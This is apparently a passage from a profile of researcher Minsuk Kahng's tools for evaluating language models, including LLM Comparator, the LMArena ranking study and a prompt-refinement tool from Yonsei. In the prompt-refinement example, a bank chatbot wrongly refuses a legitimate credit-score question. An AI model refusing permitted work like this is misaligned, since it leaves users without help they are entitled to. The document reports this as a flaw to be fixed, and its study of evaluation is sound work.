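More recent work also favours combining automatic search with human judgement, though not conclusively. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) watched 13 data scientists use *Divisi*, a tool that searches for subgroups and lets people adjust the results. Several expected delays to be a common complaint in an airline survey, but the algorithm kept finding groups who were unhappy with things like the Wi-Fi and online boarding, which the participants might never have checked on their own. However, the study did not compare Divisi with another tool,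 and five participants wondered whether some of the patterns were due to chance or spurious correlations, which Divisi could not determine.

Automatic methods have improved too. *CB-SLICE* (2026) recovers known failures, finds new ones and explains them using concepts that the model has learned, though it may do worse when those concepts are noisy or incomplete. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to write the descriptions that Johnson's students had to write, then gives experts a visual tool for testing them. *GH-ESD* (2025) also generates hypotheses automatically, but concludes that finding failures on a large scale will probably need closer integration with human reasoning, because an automatic list may be incomplete.

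The closest thing to a direct comparison between automatic methods and people involves AI agents, not image models. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), an automatic method covered at least 70 percent of the failure types that experts had identified by hand on each of three benchmarks, and 91 percent on one. That is impressive, but the experts were reading records, not using a tool like VLSlice.

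Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of human-guided and fully automatic search on the same model. The design of *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) could be adapted for one. The researchers planted flaws in medical models, so they knew what there was to find when they compared a language model's audit with a scripted search.

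## Evaluating language models at Google and Yonsei

An engineer who has retrained a chatbot needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Because prompts often have no single correct answer, a common method is side-by-side evaluation, in which both versions respond to the same prompts and a judge decides which response in each pair is better. Having people judge responses to thousands of prompts is slow and expensive, so Google's developers usually use another LLM as the judge first and save human raters for later. Much of Kahng's work at Google was about making sense of the results of these evaluations.

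### How an LLM judge produces a win rate

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which an LLM judge compares two models' responses to a prompt. The judge outputs an explanation of which response is better and a rating on a seven-point scale. A program converts the rating to a number, such as 1.5 if the first model's response is much better, 0.5 if slightly better and −1.5 if much worse.

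A judge may give a different rating if it sees the same two responses in the opposite order, a fault known as position bias. Its ratings can also vary from one run to the next. Google's software therefore collects several ratings for each prompt, half of them with the order swapped, and averages them. Here are six invented ratings for one prompt, where positive numbers favour the new model:

| Order of the responses | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
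|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Old model first | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.17 |

The average of all six is 0.33. A typical threshold for a win is 0.25, so the new model narrowly wins this prompt. From the first row alone, it would have seemed to win easily.

The win rate is the share of prompts that a model wins. Suppose a new model wins 54 of 100 prompts and loses the other 46. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the two models could easily be equally good. Now suppose 60 of the prompts were factual questions, of which the new model won 42, and 40 were requests for poems, of which it won 12. Its win rates are then 70 percent and 30 percent, and neither is likely to be due to chance. The new model is better at factual questions and worse at poems, but the overall win rate doesn't show this difference.

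A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. If all 54 wins were slight (0.5) and all 46 losses were heavy (−1.5), the average score would be −0.42, in favour of the old model.

### What LLM Comparator shows

Kahng built LLM Comparator with Ian Tenney, Michael Terry, Lucas Dixon and six other colleagues at Google. It is meant to help developers see when one model does better than another, why the judge prefers it and how the responses differ. The team had talked to more than 20 engineers and researchers, who typically read the results in spreadsheets, where long responses are hard to compare.

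In LLM Comparator, a table takes up more than half the screen. Each row has a prompt, the two models' responses and the average score. Words that appear in both responses are green. Clicking on a score opens the individual ratings and the judge's reasons for them.

Charts next to the table summarise the results and act as filters. One shows the average score and win rate, with margins of error, for each category of prompt, such as coding or email writing.

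Another chart groups the judge's reasons into themes. An LLM first shortens the reasons to bullet points and proposes three to five themes based on a sample of these points. The software then compares each bullet point with each theme using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and matches the pairs that are similar enough. A bullet point can match several themes or none. The LLM proposes more themes for the unmatched points until there are ten. The chart shows how often each theme, such as "is more concise", counted in favour of each model.

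LLM Comparator's remaining charts show differences in wording. The tool lists phrases that one model uses much more than the other. In the paper's example data, "Here's an example" appears 60 times in one model's responses and five times in the other's. Users can also write their own tests, for example to count words or detect bulleted lists.

In the paper's imagined example, an engineer called Alice has trained a new model on more recent information, and it has a win rate of 54 percent. It does especially well on news. The judge often rates its responses as more detailed and more up to date, while the old model's responses often include "I'm sorry but". Alice is pleased, but she wonders whether the new model, which rarely uses that phrase, is giving false information. The judge's scores can't show whether it is, so she asks a colleague who works on that problem.

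### Use at Google and public release

Six Google employees each spent about 45 minutes with the tool, mostly analysing a recent evaluation of their own. Two began by reading examples closely. Three looked for faults they already knew about, such as needless apologies or too much bold text. The themes also helped participants find problems they hadn't looked for. One participant followed a theme about conciseness, counted the words in the responses and found some irrelevant ones of only one or two words.

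In a survey of 26 repeat users, 18 said they often or always spent time reading individual prompts and responses. Twenty-two were satisfied with how the tool supported this, but only 12 were satisfied with how it supported the search for patterns. Twenty of the 24 who answered the question found the tool helpful for confidently telling two models apart. The respondents had chosen to keep using the tool, so they probably rated it higher than a random sample of users would. As with ActiVis, nobody measured whether the models improved.

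The usage figures are more impressive than those for ActiVis. In an earlier paper on the tool, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) counted over 400 users and 1,000 evaluations in the first three months. After five months, the tool had over 1,000 users and 2,500 evaluations. Most people only tried it a few times, though. About 280 had analysed at least three evaluations, and just over 100 had opened ten or more.

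Google also released the tool publicly as a web app with a Python library. Google's *LLM Comparator* page links to a demonstration that compares two versions of Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. According to PAIR's GitHub page for the tool, the project's owner archived the code on 12 February 2026. People can still read and copy it, but the public version is no longer being developed there.

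### Can anyone trust the judge?

In the Gemma demonstration, the judge rates version 1.1 higher than version 1.0, mostly because of the amount of detail. Version 1.1 also uses more bulleted lists and never begins a response with "Sure", which version 1.0 often does. Version 1.1 may be the better model, or it may just write in a style that the judge scores highly.

Swapping the order of the responses corrects only position bias. A judge that favours long responses will do so in either order, and averaging more of its ratings won't remove that bias.

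Newer LLMs are still unreliable judges, even of mathematics. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), including Kahng, studied data from LMArena, a website where people compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to check the responses to 2,773 maths prompts with definite answers. The two judges agreed on both responses for only 2,143 prompts, or 77 percent. At least one judge must have been wrong on each of the other 630, assuming the questions did have definite answers.

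Human votes are also an imperfect standard. When the LLM judges agreed that one response was right and the other wrong, people had picked the right one only 74 percent of the time. When both were right, people still chose a winner in 56 percent of cases, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation. A judge trained to match such votes could learn the same preferences.

LLM Comparator makes it easier to notice a biased judge. A user who suspects that the judge prefers longer responses can compare word counts. One of the six participants hid the scores and tried to predict them before looking. Users can also load human ratings and see where the judge disagrees with them. But they need those ratings, or a lot of careful reading, to find out how often the judge is wrong.

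The themes need particular caution because LLMs produce both the reasons and the summary, and the judge's explanation may not be what determined its rating. In a test on ten pairs of models, the ten themes covered only about 43 percent of the reasons on average. The tool matched reasons to themes better than two standard methods did, but its matches overlapped only partly with those of a slower, more accurate language model (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The themes are therefore best used to find responses worth reading.

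### Reading the data

For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024), Qian, Reif and Kahng interviewed ten people at Google who worked with text data for LLMs. All ten found it hard to assess the quality of their data, but they did not agree on what quality meant. One said that someone might think a dataset was really high-quality, "but there's no objective".

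All ten participants used spreadsheets and checked data by looking at a handful of examples. One described reading the first ten "and then maybe some in the middle". Many also wrote their own analysis code. One model developer said they looked at the training data only when the trained model did something unexpected. The sample is small and from a single company, but it is worrying that people building some of the world's most widely used models relied so much on spot checks.

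Emily Reif, Kahng and two colleagues built AutoHistograms to make such checks more systematic. The tool, described in *Automatic Histograms* (2024), uses an LLM to find the features that matter in a particular dataset, such as instruments and genres in texts about music, and charts how often each value occurs. Users can search the charts or ask for new ones. A chart could quickly show that a medical dataset hardly mentions a common disease, which someone reading only the first ten examples would probably miss. The ten practitioners from the interviews also tried the tool.

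Kahng also worked with people outside Google on Adversarial Nibbler (2024; first author Jessica Quaye), a public project for red teaming image generators, which means deliberately testing them for harmful or unwanted outputs so that developers can fix them. Lee and Kahng (2025) explain in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* that the project recruited people from diverse communities because automated tests have limited creativity and coverage. The engineers who write those tests may not think of a harm that is obvious to people in a particular community.

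### Growing a test set at Yonsei

Minjae Lee, a master's student at Yonsei, wrote *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* with Kahng for CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The paper is about the standing instructions that developers write to control an LLM inside an app. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners, who described constantly making small edits to these instructions. One had spent two months doing nothing else. The practitioners mostly judged each edit by gut feeling, because checking responses properly took too long.

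Lee and Kahng's tool has the developer improve the instructions and a set of test cases together. Take a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions:

1. An LLM writes questions that the current instructions might not handle well, such as how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses to answer because it treats this as a question about employment, and the developer marks the refusal as incorrect.
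2. The developer gives a reason, either by choosing one that the tool suggests or by writing one. Here it is that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even when they mention other parts of life.
3. The tool generates three similar questions, and the developer marks the chatbot's responses to see whether the reason applies more widely.
4. The tool suggests a new line for the instructions, which the developer can accept, edit or reject.
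5. The chatbot answers every saved test question again under the new instructions. An LLM judge gives each response a first rating, using the developer's earlier ratings as examples, and the developer can overrule it.

The last step guards against the common problem of fixing one failure and causing another. It also gives the judge the developer's own standard, whereas LLM Comparator gives its judge a general instruction to pick the better response.

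The researchers tested the tool with 16 university students in South Korea, who wrote instructions for an LLM that moderates comments. Each student used the full tool for one website and a simpler editor for another, spending up to ten minutes on each. The students then labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers compared these labels with the decisions the LLM made when following each student's instructions.

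They measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model flags acceptable comments or misses problematic ones:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + wrong flags + missed comments)

If a student considers eight comments problematic and the model flags seven, five of them correctly, the model has made two wrong flags and missed three comments. F1 is then 10 / (10 + 2 + 3), or 0.67. The average F1 in the study was 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the simple editor, a statistically significant difference. Students also built larger test sets with the full tool (14 cases on average, compared with eight), and the share of added cases that exposed a failure was about twice as high.

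This is better evidence than most of Kahng's earlier tools have, because it measures whether the model ended up doing what the person wanted. However, the study can't show which feature helped, since the simple editor had neither generated test cases nor suggestions. A simulation with rule-based users instead of people suggests that the reasons and similar examples help. One round of the full process raised accuracy from 40 to 50 percent, but only to 43 percent without them. With the full process, accuracy had levelled off at about 59 percent after eight rounds, so the problem is still far from solved.

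### Whose prompts decide the ranking?

*Who Defines "Best"?* applies Kahng's long-standing interest in subsets of data to public rankings of LLMs. It appeared at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. LMArena combines its users' votes into a single ranking. Jung and colleagues analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 on 53 models, and sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics within 53 broader categories.

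About 30 percent of the prompts were about programming and software development. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and people picked one response as better for 79 percent of these, even though the responses often barely differed. In another 205, people asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular test question.

Some category rankings closely matched the overall ranking, but others were very different. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics. The top model overall could be a poor choice for a company that wants to process its data.

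The team built an interface where people choose the categories they care about, give some of them extra weight and see a new ranking. Ten people with experience of AI models tried it in 45-minute sessions. One noticed a model with a 100 percent win rate in maths education, but ignored the result because there were so few votes. Participants liked being able to leave out irrelevant topics and read the prompts behind a result.

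The study did not test whether participants chose better models. A custom ranking is also easy to misuse, because a manager who already favours one model can adjust the weights until it wins. New weights also don't correct the votes, and voters often reward style in mathematics.

Kahng also wrote *Transformer Explainer*, another CHI 2026 paper, with Chau and seven others. In it, he returns to teaching tools like GAN Lab, this time for people learning about the transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs.

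### Kahng's view of AI safety

Kahng writes that AI systems are "inherently imperfect" and that they fail unexpectedly, reflect biases and raise safety concerns. He believes the best way to address these problems is to help people engage actively with the data behind the systems. He does not appear to have commented publicly on long-term AI risk or regulation.

The best argument for his view is that somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. The chatbot's refusal to discuss credit scores was a mistake only because the bank wanted to help with such questions, and even a more capable judge would have needed to be told that. People often work out what they want by looking at examples, as several of Lee and Kahng's participants said they did. Some disagreements are also about values. LMArena's voters showed no clear preference when they compared a response that took a side in a political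 or historical dispute with one that presented several views.

The main objection is that people can't read enough examples. One practitioner at Google said having an expert go through thousands of examples was "not scalable", and one of Lee and Kahng's interviewees could arrange human review only about once a month. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous response to one prompt in 1,000. Someone who reads 100 random responses has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

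AI agents make this harder, because a single task can involve hundreds of steps and the mistake may be in any of them. Kahng lists the debugging of agents as a research interest, but agents do not appear in any of the paper titles on the Yonsei list.

His tools partly address the objection by having a model search first, so that people read only what seems important. But people may then miss what the model misses and stop checking its work. One of Lee and Kahng's participants worried that some users "might give up on thinking for themselves". Kahng's approach therefore seems strongest for setting standards and checking automatic judges against them. It is much weaker for catching rare failures, where most of the searching will have to be automatic.
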